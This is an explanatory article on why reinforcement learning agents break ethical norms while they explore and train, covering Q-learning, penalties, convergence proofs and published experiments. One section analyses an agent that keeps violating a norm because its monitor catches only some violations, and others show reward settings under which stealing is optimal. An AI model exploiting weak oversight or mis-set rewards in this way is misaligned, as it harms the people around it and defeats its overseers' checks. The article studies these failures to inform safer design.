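# Ethical norm violations while reinforcement learning agents explore and train

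## What is a norm violation for an agent that learns from rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually comes to favor the actions that have earned it the most reward. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, control robots and drive cars.

Agents that work among people are subject to norms, which are rules that make an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. A norm may be legal (a speed limit), social (queuing) or ethical (treating people fairly). Designers usually teach a reinforcement learning agent a norm by reducing its reward whenever it breaks the norm. An agent with no other information about the norm then has to break it to learn it. A proof that the agent will behave well once it has finished learning does not cover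 its behavior while it is still learning.

The problem belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build autonomous systems that behave ethically. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work that applies reinforcement learning to this aim and found that publications rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. In most of the papers, researchers change either the reward function, so that ethical conduct earns more reward, or the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

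### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the learner's surroundings is the Markov decision process. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, defines it by four components:

- a set of states $S$, each a description of the situation as the agent perceives it;
- for each state $s$, the set of actions $A(s)$ open to the agent there;
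- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose a robot that fetches groceries is standing in a shop with unpaid goods in its basket. It can walk straight out, or pay at the till first. Its designers give it 10 points for getting outside with the goods and deduct 1 point for the time spent at the till.

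"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A robot whose state contained only its position in a shop could not tell an honest exit from a theft, because both would be the same step through the same door. The state also has to include whether the robot has paid.

A policy, written $\pi$, assigns an action to each state (or a probability to each action). The aim of learning is a policy that earns the largest expected total of rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

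$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight out is worth 10 to the grocery robot, while paying first is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, so the best policy under these rewards is to steal.

Figures like this 10 and this 8 are Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. A simple learner keeps a table with one such number for every state-action pair, that is, for each action considered in each particular situation. It does not start with the right numbers. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, corrects them one step at a time. After the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

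$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the highest value currently in the table for the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this difference the agent corrects in one update. If the agent visits every state-action pair enough times, the table entries converge to the true Q-values, and the agent's converged policy is to take the highest-valued action in each state.

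An agent that always took the action with the highest current Q-value might never try the others and so never correct their values. It therefore needs to explore, which means taking actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. A common method is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the lower-valued one in 5 per cent of its decisions, since half of the random picks land on the higher-valued one.

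Q-learning therefore involves two policies during learning. The agent follows the behaviour policy, which includes random moves. Because of its "max" term, the update estimates the value of a different policy that makes no random moves. A theorem about what Q-learning converges to concerns this second policy, but a person in the shop while the robot learns is exposed to the behaviour policy.

### What counts as breaking a norm

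Norm violations can be described in the terms of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which defines the other terms using obligation. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. In the shop, customers are obliged to pay for what they take, so they are forbidden to leave with unpaid goods. They are permitted to put an item back on its shelf because they have no obligation not to. The entry also distinguishes obligation from necessity, since people sometimes fail to meet their obligations, whereas whatever is necessary is the case.

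Real norms have conditions and exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The permission overrides the prohibition for that one manoeuvre. A second kind of rule, the constitutive norm, defines what counts as what. In an example from Alcaraz, taking an item from a store and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the store's manager. Whether an action such as walking through a door violates a norm therefore depends on the state in which the agent takes it, so violations have to be judged for state-action pairs rather than for actions alone.

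A norm violation is an action, or a failure to act, that breaks a norm in force at that moment. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use a simulated supermarket with twelve monitors that detect violations. One monitor detects when a shopper leaves with food they have not bought. Another detects when a shopper stands too close to the exit for too long, which takes no action at all. What the agent has learned so far does not affect the monitors. An untrained robot that leaves with an unpaid-for chicken breaks the shoplifting norm just as a trained one does, and the shop's loss is the same, though people may well blame the untrained robot less.

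A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect once somebody has broken another norm, so it matters a good deal for agents that are bound to make mistakes. In examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, a person who has hurt a friend should apologise, and a reader who returns library books late must pay a fine. Similarly, the robot that has left without paying should go back and pay.

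Such obligations are hard to formalise. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, and it ought to be that if you keep it you do not apologise. Suppose also that if you break the promise you ought to apologise, and that you do break it. These four statements seem consistent in ordinary English, but they produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic, because the first two imply that you ought not to apologise and the last two imply that you ought to. Philosophers have proposed many ways to fix this. For a learning agent, the practical difficulty is simpler and comes from the penalties.

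### Teaching norms by penalty

Neufeld describes the typical approach as punishing the state-action pairs that do not comply, and writes it as a second reward function for a set of norms $\mathcal{N}$:

$$R_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if action } a \text{ breaks } \mathcal{N} \text{ in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$, the penalty, is a negative number. The designer has to settle where the penalties fall and how large they are.

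If the designer simply adds the penalty to the other rewards, the size of the penalty matters. For the grocery robot, a penalty of 1 point for leaving without paying lowers the value of theft from 10 to 9, which is still above the 8 for paying, so the robot keeps stealing. Any penalty above 2 points makes paying more valuable than theft, and a penalty of 50 points lowers the value of theft to −40. Scheutz and Little used a 50-point penalty in one of their tasks, in which an agent had to find the shopping baskets. The agent received 1,000 points for arriving and lost 1 point for each time step and 50 for each violation.

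The penalty changes the table through the ordinary update. If both entries start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first theft moves the entry for walking out from 0 to −20. Until then, the entry stays at 0, however large a penalty the designers have set.

A reward is an odd way to express a prohibition. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that good and bad come in degrees, as rewards do, while right and wrong do not. Alcaraz raises the same worry about AJAR, an earlier framework he helped to design, which turns ethical judgements into numbers and combines them with the task reward. He finds this acceptable where ethics calls for compromise, but a mistake where a norm is a duty that good task performance cannot make up for violating. One remedy is to keep the reward functions for the task and for compliance separate and give compliance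 priority. Neufeld proves that the same policies are optimal under the compliance function whatever negative number the designer picks for $p$.

Keeping the functions apart does not help with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the robot at the till can pay, tell the staff that it cannot pay, or walk out. The norms require it to pay and, if it does not pay, to tell the staff. Neufeld's system checks each action with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from a written set of norms. Because the robot can take only one action at a time, the duty to pay implies a prohibition on the other two actions, which overrides the secondary duty to tell the staff. Telling the staff and walking out then incur the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to prefer telling the staff, the lesser wrong. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates,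 and leaves open whether an agent could learn such cases without further help from the theorem prover.

### Norms inside and outside the agent

An agent can learn to avoid penalised actions without representing any norm. After training, the grocery robot's table has a low number next to "walk out" in the state "goods not paid for". The table doesn't show that the number is low because of theft, and a locked door or a long detour could have produced a similar one. Scheutz and Little call this the implicit approach. In the explicit approach, the agent represents the norm itself, usually as a formula in some logic, and uses it to decide what to do.

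An explicit agent can justify an action by citing the norm it followed, and where two norms conflict it can name both. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, the only justification available to an implicit agent is that the action maximised the reward. The two kinds of agent also differ when norms change. With normative restraining bolts, a technique that enforces norms through penalties, designers have to tune the rewards by trial and error and retrain the agent to accommodate an update, according to an article on AIhub.

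Explicit norms have their own drawbacks. Someone must write them down, or the agent must extract them from examples, and an instruction such as "do not steal" must still be linked to particular movements in a particular shop. Alcaraz adds that purely logical methods struggle in large and uncertain environments, where learning does well. But learning from penalties doesn't guarantee exactly what the agent has learnt, including which norm it will favour when two conflict.

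Many systems combine explicit norms with penalties. In Neufeld's system, the supervising module contains the norms as explicit formulas, but the learner receives only the penalties, so it has no more access to the rules than the grocery robot does. Wherever an explicit norm is stored, it can be available before the agent's first action, and a checking component can use it to stop a forbidden action before the agent carries it out, whereas a penalty gives the agent information only after the agent has incurred it.

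### Training, use, and use while learning continues

An agent's working life can include three periods, and a claim about its conduct may hold in one and fail in another.

During training, the agent explores, its Q-values change from step to step, and the behaviour policy determines what it does. Once deployed with a fixed policy, the agent stops updating and making random moves, and applies whatever policy training produced. In deployment-time learning, the agent works in the real world while its policy is still changing. Alcaraz mentions one existing application, warehouse robots that learn while they operate alongside workers.

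Published results often describe the agent's fixed policy after training. Neufeld trained agents on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man under a norm against eating ghosts, using 9,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. In the test games, an ordinary Q-learning agent ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game, while agents trained with a penalty for violating the norm ate 0.142. These averages don't show how many ghosts the agents ate during the 9,000 training games.

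People can also test a fixed policy before they rely on it. If an agent breaks a norm in some share of 1,000 test games, and neither the agent nor its surroundings change, that share is a fair forecast for the next 1,000. The forecast becomes less reliable once the agent resumes learning, because learning changes the policy that people tested.

It therefore remains unclear what anyone can guarantee about an agent's conduct while it is learning, whether in training or in use. Vishwanath and colleagues observe that requiring ethical behaviour during training makes the task one of safe reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field that developed more around physical dangers than social rules. They regard it as established that its techniques can achieve a good deal of ethical behaviour, and they urge researchers to concentrate on how to represent ethics as objectives and constraints. That advice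 is sound when training harms nobody, but when an agent learns among people, it also matters how many violations those techniques allow while it learns.

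## Why does learning by trial and error lead an agent to break norms?

Two shops can look the same to a grocery robot and give it the same reward for every action except walking out with food without paying. In shop A, which sells its food, the robot loses 50 points for doing this. In shop B, which gives its food away, it loses nothing. If the robot always stops at the till, it can never find out which shop it is in, because its experience is the same in both. It has to walk straight out to find out, which means stealing the food if it is in shop A.

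Choosing actions at random does not avoid this problem. Let $q$ be the probability that a robot ever tries walking straight out. Until it does, its experience is identical in both shops, so $q$ is the same in both. The robot therefore steals in shop A with probability $q$, and in shop B it misses the quicker way out with probability $1-q$. These probabilities add up to 1, so no learning method can make both small.

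*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes an extreme case called the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two actions brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited loss, and the agent can do no better than guess. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent must also keep one or more safety scores above a set level. The paper states that, without further assumptions, an agent that doesn't know the constraints at the start cannot explore without violating them, because it must try an unsafe action at least once to learn that it is unsafe.

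All this assumes that the robot can learn about the norm only from the penalty. It has no price labels to read, no written rule, no other customers to watch and nobody to ask, and it has never been in a similar shop. Any one of these sources of information could let it tell the two shops apart before it reached the door. Most people learn from such sources that they shouldn't shoplift, without ever trying it.

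A robot that already knows that paying is permitted could keep paying. It would never steal, but it would learn nothing about the other way out. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) shows that if the actions a learner knows to be safe reveal nothing about the rest, and the learner satisfies its constraints in every round, it falls behind the best permitted policy by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In shop B, the grocery robot would score 2 points less on each trip by going to the till than by walking straight out.

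The example of the two shops explains only one violation, and real learners commit many more. The simulated shopper that Scheutz and Little trained could commit more than 50 in a single early episode (one attempt at the task). Such violations have three distinct causes. The agent may not yet have received the penalty in its current state. It may have received the penalty but still make random moves. Or it may have misjudged the action's value because its experience so far was unrepresentative or came from a state where the norm did not apply.

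### Not yet knowing the penalty

Take an agent whose Q-values all start at 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. To keep the sums simple, ignore later rewards. In a certain state, one action is forbidden and costs 50 points, and one permitted action costs 1 point. The first violation changes the entry for the forbidden action to

$$0 + 0.1 \times (-50 - 0) = -5$$

The permitted action's estimated value never falls below −1, so a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, will not break the norm in that state again. Its estimate for the norm-breaking action, −5, is still far from the true −50, but the agent only needs to rank the two actions correctly.

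A smaller penalty takes more violations to have this effect. With a penalty of 5 points, the entry falls to −0.5, then −0.95, then −1.36, so the agent has to break the norm three times before the entry drops below −1. A penalty larger than 50 doesn't help, since one violation is already enough at 50.

This agent breaks the norm even if it never makes a random move. Suppose it takes the permitted action first. That action's value falls from 0 to −0.1, so the forbidden action, still at 0, now has the highest value. The agent takes it on its next visit. If there were ten actions, each with a negative reward, the agent would have tried all of them by its tenth visit.

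Designers could instead start the table at −100, so that untried actions look bad. The first action the agent takes will then look better than all the others, and a greedy agent will repeat it forever. If that action is the permitted one, its entry rises to −90.1 and the agent never breaks the norm, though it never discovers anything better either. If it is the forbidden one, its entry rises to −95, still above −100, so the agent keeps breaking the norm. Pessimistic starting values therefore only help an agent that starts with a permitted action.

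Because each state has its own entries in the table, a violation in one state teaches the agent nothing about the others. If there are 400 states like this one, the agent may have to violate the norm once in each. Taking later rewards into account doesn't usually help, because the Q-learning update uses only the highest value in the next state. As long as a permitted action there has a higher value than the forbidden one, the forbidden action's low value doesn't affect any other entry.

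Four hundred is a fairly small number of states. Scheutz and Little's supermarket grid has 437 positions, and for the full shopping task they also recorded facts such as whether the agent was holding a basket. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so three could turn 400 states into 3,200.

### Random moves after the agent has met the penalty

Now suppose that the agent has met the penalty everywhere and ranks the forbidden action last in every state. It has ten actions to choose from, one of them always forbidden, and it follows the epsilon-greedy rule with $\epsilon = 0.05$. At each step it picks the forbidden action with probability $0.05/10 = 0.005$. In an episode of 100 steps, that gives

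$$100 \times 0.005 = 0.5$$

expected violations. About 39 per cent of episodes will contain at least one. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the random moves ignore the table.

Random moves keep causing violations for as long as the agent explores, whereas violations from ignorance stop once it has tried everything. After 800 episodes, random moves alone have caused as many violations as the 400 first encounters, and after 10,000 episodes they have caused about 5,000.

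Designers often reduce $\epsilon$ as training goes on. If they divide it by the episode number, so that it is 0.05 in the first episode, 0.025 in the second and so on, the expected total over 10,000 episodes falls from 5,000 to about 5. But the agent then explores much less and can miss rare events. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent which explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may never learn about features of its environment that appear at longer and longer intervals.

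A simpler fix is to leave penalised actions out of the random draw. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, analyse a learner that does this by keeping a list of actions that might be safe and permanently removing an action the first time it causes damage. Safe actions never cause damage in this model, so the learner never removes one by mistake. If every violation brought a penalty, such a learner would break each norm once in each state and then stop.

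### Violations that nobody detects

In practice, a monitor may miss violations. Suppose it catches only one in twenty. A violation that it catches costs the agent 50 points, and one that it misses earns the agent 2, perhaps because breaking the norm saves time. The average value of a violation is

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times (-50) = -0.6$$

If the permitted action is worth 0, the agent would do better to comply. But until the monitor first catches the agent, each violation raises the entry for the forbidden action, from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.38, and so on. A greedy agent that has broken the norm once without being caught will therefore keep breaking it until the monitor catches it. That takes $1/0.05 = 20$ violations on average, including the one that the monitor catches, and more than 60 in about 5 per cent of cases.

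Castellano and colleagues derive the same formula for actions that cause damage only some of the time. If an unsafe action causes damage with probability $p$, their learner takes it $1/p$ times on average before ruling it out, and the expected total is at most the sum of $1/p$ over all unsafe actions. For 400 states and a monitor that catches one violation in twenty, the sum is 8,000.

One penalty may not be enough for an agent that keeps exploring. Suppose the monitor first catches it on its twentieth violation. The entry for the forbidden action falls from about 1.73 to −3.44, so the agent stops choosing the action greedily, but it still takes it occasionally through random moves. If the monitor misses the next ten of these violations, which happens 60 per cent of the time, the entry rises above 0 again and the agent goes back to breaking the norm at every opportunity. The agent misestimates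 the action's value because a fixed learning rate of 0.1 gives recent results far more weight than old ones, so the effect of the penalty gradually fades.

Averaging all results equally would eventually correct this, but slowly. The mean result is only 0.6 points below zero, while individual results have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The agent would need to commit roughly 1,400 violations before the mean's distance from zero was twice the standard error of its estimate.

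Accurate value estimates do not always prevent violations either. If the permitted action loses 1 point, as it did earlier, and breaking the norm loses only 0.6 points on average, an agent that has learned every value correctly will keep breaking the norm indefinitely. Because the fault lies in the rewards rather than the learning, the designers would have to raise the penalty above 58 points or build a monitor that catches at least 6 per cent of violations.

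### Carrying a lesson from one state to another

Larger systems replace the table with a function, usually a neural network, that calculates Q-values from features of the state. A penalty in one state therefore also changes the estimates for similar states. If the function treats the 400 states as 20 groups of 20, the agent may need only 20 first violations. With the monitor that catches one violation in twenty, the expected total falls from 8,000 to 400.

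This works if similar situations really do have similar values. Liaw and Plaut state the assumption precisely for an agent that can either act or do nothing. If $r(x)$ is the reward for acting in situation $x$, then for any two situations

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between them and $L$ is a constant. Suppose that acting earns 1 point in a familiar situation and that $L$ is 2. Within half a unit of that situation, acting cannot earn less than 0, so the agent can safely try it. Ten units away, it could earn as little as −19, and the agent's good experience in the familiar situation no longer protects anyone.

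Norms fit this assumption badly. Two states of the shop may differ only in whether the robot has paid, yet walking out is worth 10 if it has and −40 if it has not. To allow such a jump between similar states, $L$ would have to be very large, and the agent could then infer almost nothing about one state from another.

An agent that generalises anyway can go wrong in both directions. Suppose the robot's network overlooks payment and gives "walk out" the same value whether or not the robot has paid. If nine out of ten exits so far were honest, that value is about

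$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-40) = 5$$

Going to the till first is then worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$, so the robot steals, although it has already lost 50 points for every earlier theft. The shared value falls as thefts become more common, and drops below 0 once they make up more than a fifth of all exits. A robot that can stand still without losing points will then stop leaving the shop, even when it has paid for its food. If it stops near the door, it breaks the norm against blocking the exit.

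### How few violations are possible?

If every violation is penalised and the agent cannot generalise, an agent that tries everything commits at least one violation for each forbidden state-action pair. Noisy feedback raises this minimum, and for agents that aim to do well in every environment, the minimum keeps rising as long as they learn.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, prove this for a learner that repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. Their main example is a clinical trial, where the actions are doses of a drug. Each dose has an unknown average benefit and an unknown average risk, and the norm is a limit $\alpha$ on the average risk. Any learner that performs well on all problems of this kind must take each inferior action, including the unsafe ones, a number of times that grows at least as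 fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. For an unsafe action with risk $\nu$ that is more beneficial than the best safe one, the minimum is roughly

$$\frac{\log T}{d(\nu \,\|\, \alpha)}, \qquad d(\nu \,\|\, \alpha) = \nu \log\frac{\nu}{\alpha} + (1-\nu)\log\frac{1-\nu}{1-\alpha}$$

The quantity $d$ is close to 0 when the risk is just above the limit, because the learner then needs a great many observations to tell the two apart.

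Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with figures from a real arthritis trial, and set the limit at an infection rate of 21 per cent. The highest dose helped 53.7 per cent of patients, compared with 46.9 per cent for the best safe dose, but its infection rate was 29.3 per cent. For these figures, $d$ is about 0.019, and the formula implies that about 570 of 50,000 simulated patients have to receive the unsafe dose. This is only a rough estimate, since the proof concerns the limit of very large $T$.

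As with the two shops, however many infections the learner has seen, they could be bad luck, and the dose could still be within the limit and better than all the others. Seeing more patients makes this less likely but never impossible, and if the learner wrongly gives up on the best dose, the loss grows with every round.

The number of unsafe choices need not grow logarithmically if the designer accepts losing some safe actions. In one version of their method, Castellano and colleagues tolerate a small rate of damage, run a statistical test on each action and permanently drop any action that fails. The expected number of unsafe choices then stays below a fixed bound however long the learner runs. The test sometimes rejects a safe action, and the designer can make that rarer only by letting the learner take unsafe actions more often before it drops them.

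### When a violation cannot be undone

Counting violations makes sense when each one does limited harm. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, often ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. The assumption fails when an agent injures a customer, because the agent cannot get back to a state in which the customer is unhurt.

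Liaw and Plaut study an agent without this protection. In each round, the agent either does nothing and receives a reward of 0, or acts and receives a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Standard algorithms for repeated choices begin by trying every action once, as does one of the algorithms proposed by Chen and colleagues. Liaw and Plaut prove that a single such blind try can make the expected loss infinite.

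Liaw and Plaut use another pair of worlds to show that caution has limits too. The agent faces 100 rounds, all at a distance of 100 from anything familiar, with $L = 1$. Acting always earns 1 point in the good world and $1 - 100 = -99$ points in the bad one. An agent that acts even once loses at least 99 points if the world is bad, and an agent that never acts misses 100 points if the world is good. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected score is at least 49.5 points below the best policy's, whatever it does. In the general version of this case, where the distance grows with the number of rounds, no learner can guarantee that its average shortfall per round will shrink to zero. Liaw and Plaut advise such an agent to do nothing.

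Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely many times. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its performance eventually approaches the best that is possible from where it is. Suppose the agent has tried something $n$ times, with bad results, and gives up. Another environment behaves exactly like the real one until the next try, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that gives up after $n$ tries is not optimal in that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent cannot give up.

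If each try carries at least some fixed chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster forever is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They assume that there is no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever in the real environment. Their theorem covers any event, so the agent will also eventually either injure a customer or become permanently unable to do so.

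Asymptotic optimality is a poor standard of good conduct. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure in it, and once it is caught in one, all actions are equally bad and therefore optimal. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), even an agent that destroys itself on its first step meets the standard.

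An agent that does not aim to be optimal in every environment can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that assigns a starting probability to each environment it might be in and maximises its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent believes there is a 1 in 4 chance that the date has already come and a 1 in 2 chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, trying again has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better never to take that action again. If the second action were forbidden, the number of violations would depend on the agent's initial probabilities.

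## What do proofs that an agent will learn ethical behaviour guarantee?

Designers can sometimes prove in advance that a penalty is large enough to make an agent behave ethically in the end. For the grocery robot, any penalty above 2 points made paying worth more than stealing. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) proves that a large enough penalty always exists if the agent has one task and one moral value, its environment is finite, and it can behave ethically at all. The paper also shows how to calculate the penalty.

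### A weight that puts ethics first

The method uses two reward functions. The task reward measures how well the agent does its job. The ethical reward has a negative part that penalises norm violations and a positive part that rewards praiseworthy actions. Every policy therefore has a task value $V_0$ and an ethical value $V_e$, which are the discounted totals of the two rewards.

A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either part of the ethical reward, so good deeds cannot make up for violations. A robot that steals a chicken and gives it to a beggar is not following an ethical policy if it could have bought the chicken instead. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest task value of the ethical policies.

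Q-learning needs a single reward, so the designers multiply the ethical reward by a weight $w$ and add it to the task reward. The agent then maximises

$$V_0 + w V_e$$

Suppose a compliant policy is worth 5 on the task and has an ethical value of 0, while another is worth 8 but has an ethical value of −1 because it breaks a norm once. The compliant policy is better if $5 > 8 - w$, so the weight $w$ must be above 3. At exactly 3 the policies tie, and the agent could learn either.

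Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if an ethical policy exists, some finite weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. Their argument is short. Any unethical policy $\pi$ has a lower ethical value than the ethical-optimal policy, marked here with a star, so it loses once

$$w > \frac{V_0^{\pi} - V_0^{*}}{V_e^{*} - V_e^{\pi}}$$

The numerator is what the agent gains on the task by being unethical, and the denominator is the ethical value it gives up. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so there is a highest threshold, and a weight above it rules out every unethical policy. The ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so task reward determines which of them is best.

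The condition that an ethical policy exists corresponds to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) makes this condition stricter by requiring that an ethical policy never incurs a penalty. This excludes any environment where the agent might break a norm by accident, whatever it does.

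A finite weight can also be very large. If the policy worth 8 breaks the norm in one run out of 1,000, its ethical value is −0.001, and the weight has to be above 3,000.

### Calculating the weight

To find the smallest sufficient weight, the algorithm first uses convex hull value iteration to identify the policies that are optimal for at least one weight. This planning method stores a set of possible values for each state, whereas ordinary value iteration stores one. As the weight increases from zero, the optimal policy changes several times, each time to one with a higher ethical value. The last change is from the policy with the second-highest ethical value to the ethical-optimal policy, so comparing these two gives the minimum weight.

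Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world called the public civility game. An agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path, while a second agent walks beside it. The first agent gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. Its ethical reward is −10 for pushing the rubbish onto the other agent and 10 for pushing it into a bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

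| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Norm-abiding | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The discount factor is 0.7, so an agent that arrives on its fourth step scores $-1 - 0.7 - 0.49 + 0.343 \times 20 = 4.67$, and one that arrives on its sixth scores 0.59. The uncivil policy's ethical value of −5 equals the expected penalty if the agent loses 10 points on its first step in half of all games. The other agent stands still on its first step equally often.

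Setting the combined values of the last two policies equal gives the minimum weight:

$$0.59 + 2.4w = 1.43 + 1.2w, \qquad w = 0.7$$

A weight just above 0.52 is enough to stop the agent from hitting anyone. The extra weight is meant to make it use the bin more often.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained a Q-learning agent with a weight of 0.71. Within 1,500 episodes, its task and ethical values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, which exactly match those of the ethical policy. They do not report how often the agent pushed rubbish onto the other agent before the values settled.

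The weight depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. In the 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reduced the penalty and the reward from 10 points to 1, which raised the minimum weight from 0.7 to 7. Their description of the learning run still gives the weight as 0.71, which would make the uncivil policy optimal on the new scale, so the figure was evidently carried over from the earlier version.

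The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, including the transition probabilities and the actions that break the norm in each state. Designers who have such a description could compute the ethical-optimal policy directly and install it without a single violation, so the agent would not need to learn by trial and error. Learning is useful only if the description is too rough to compute that policy reliably. The calculated weight may then be wrong too, so the designers would be wise to add a generous margin to it.

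### What Q-learning needs in order to converge

The theorem about the weight identifies the policies that are optimal. To conclude that an agent will learn one of them, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rely on another theorem, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992. It states that the entries in a Q-learning table converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 if the environment has finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. If $\alpha_n$ is the learning rate that the agent uses on its $n$-th try of a particular state-action pair, then for every pair

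$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \alpha_n = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The rates $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ meet both requirements. The infinite sum lets the agent correct an early error of any size, and the finite sum of squares means that random variation in the results eventually averages out.

Each learning rate is at most 1, so the rates for a state-action pair can add up to infinity only if the agent tries that pair infinitely often. This applies to every pair, including the forbidden ones. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions therefore breaks each norm infinitely many times in every state where it can do so.

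An agent with a fixed $\epsilon$ does this at a steady rate. Designers can reduce the rate, but not enough to keep the total finite. In the earlier example, dividing $\epsilon$ by the episode number kept the expected number of violations from random moves to about 5 over 10,000 episodes. That number would reach 10 after about 270 million episodes and keep growing without limit.

Such a schedule may not meet the theorem's conditions. If the agent can reach a state only by making two particular random moves in the same episode, the probability that it does so in episode $k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent visits the state only a finite number of times and the theorem does not apply.

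Some states, such as standing outside the shop with unpaid goods, arise only through a violation. The grocery robot ought to go back and pay, but it has to steal first to learn the value of going back. If it learns its contrary-to-duty obligations from rewards alone, it must violate the primary norm repeatedly to practise them.

In practice, an agent only has to rank the actions correctly, which takes a finite number of tries. But the theorem puts no limit on that number and gives designers no way to tell when the agent has reached it. The 2022 article refers only to training for "enough iterations", and the figure of 1,500 episodes for the civility game comes from watching the agent learn.

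That experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it uses a fixed learning rate of 0.8 and the theorem requires the squared learning rates to have a finite sum. This is harmless in a deterministic environment, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the game as deterministic, although the other agent's first move is random.

### The weight has no effect before the first penalty

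A large weight, like a large penalty, cannot prevent the first violation, because the agent's estimate of an action's ethical value normally starts at 0, and 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0.

After that, the weight matters a great deal. Imagine an agent that has already learned its task, so that it correctly values the compliant action at 5 and the forbidden one at 8. Its designers now introduce a norm with an ethical reward of −1 per violation. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's ethical estimate for the forbidden action after $n$ violations is $-(1 - 0.9^n)$, so it switches to the compliant action once

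$$w\,(1 - 0.9^n) > 3$$

With a weight of 3.1, just above the minimum, this takes 33 violations. A weight of 6 reduces the number to 7, and a weight of 31 reduces it to 1. All three weights satisfy the theorem and lead to the same optimal policy.

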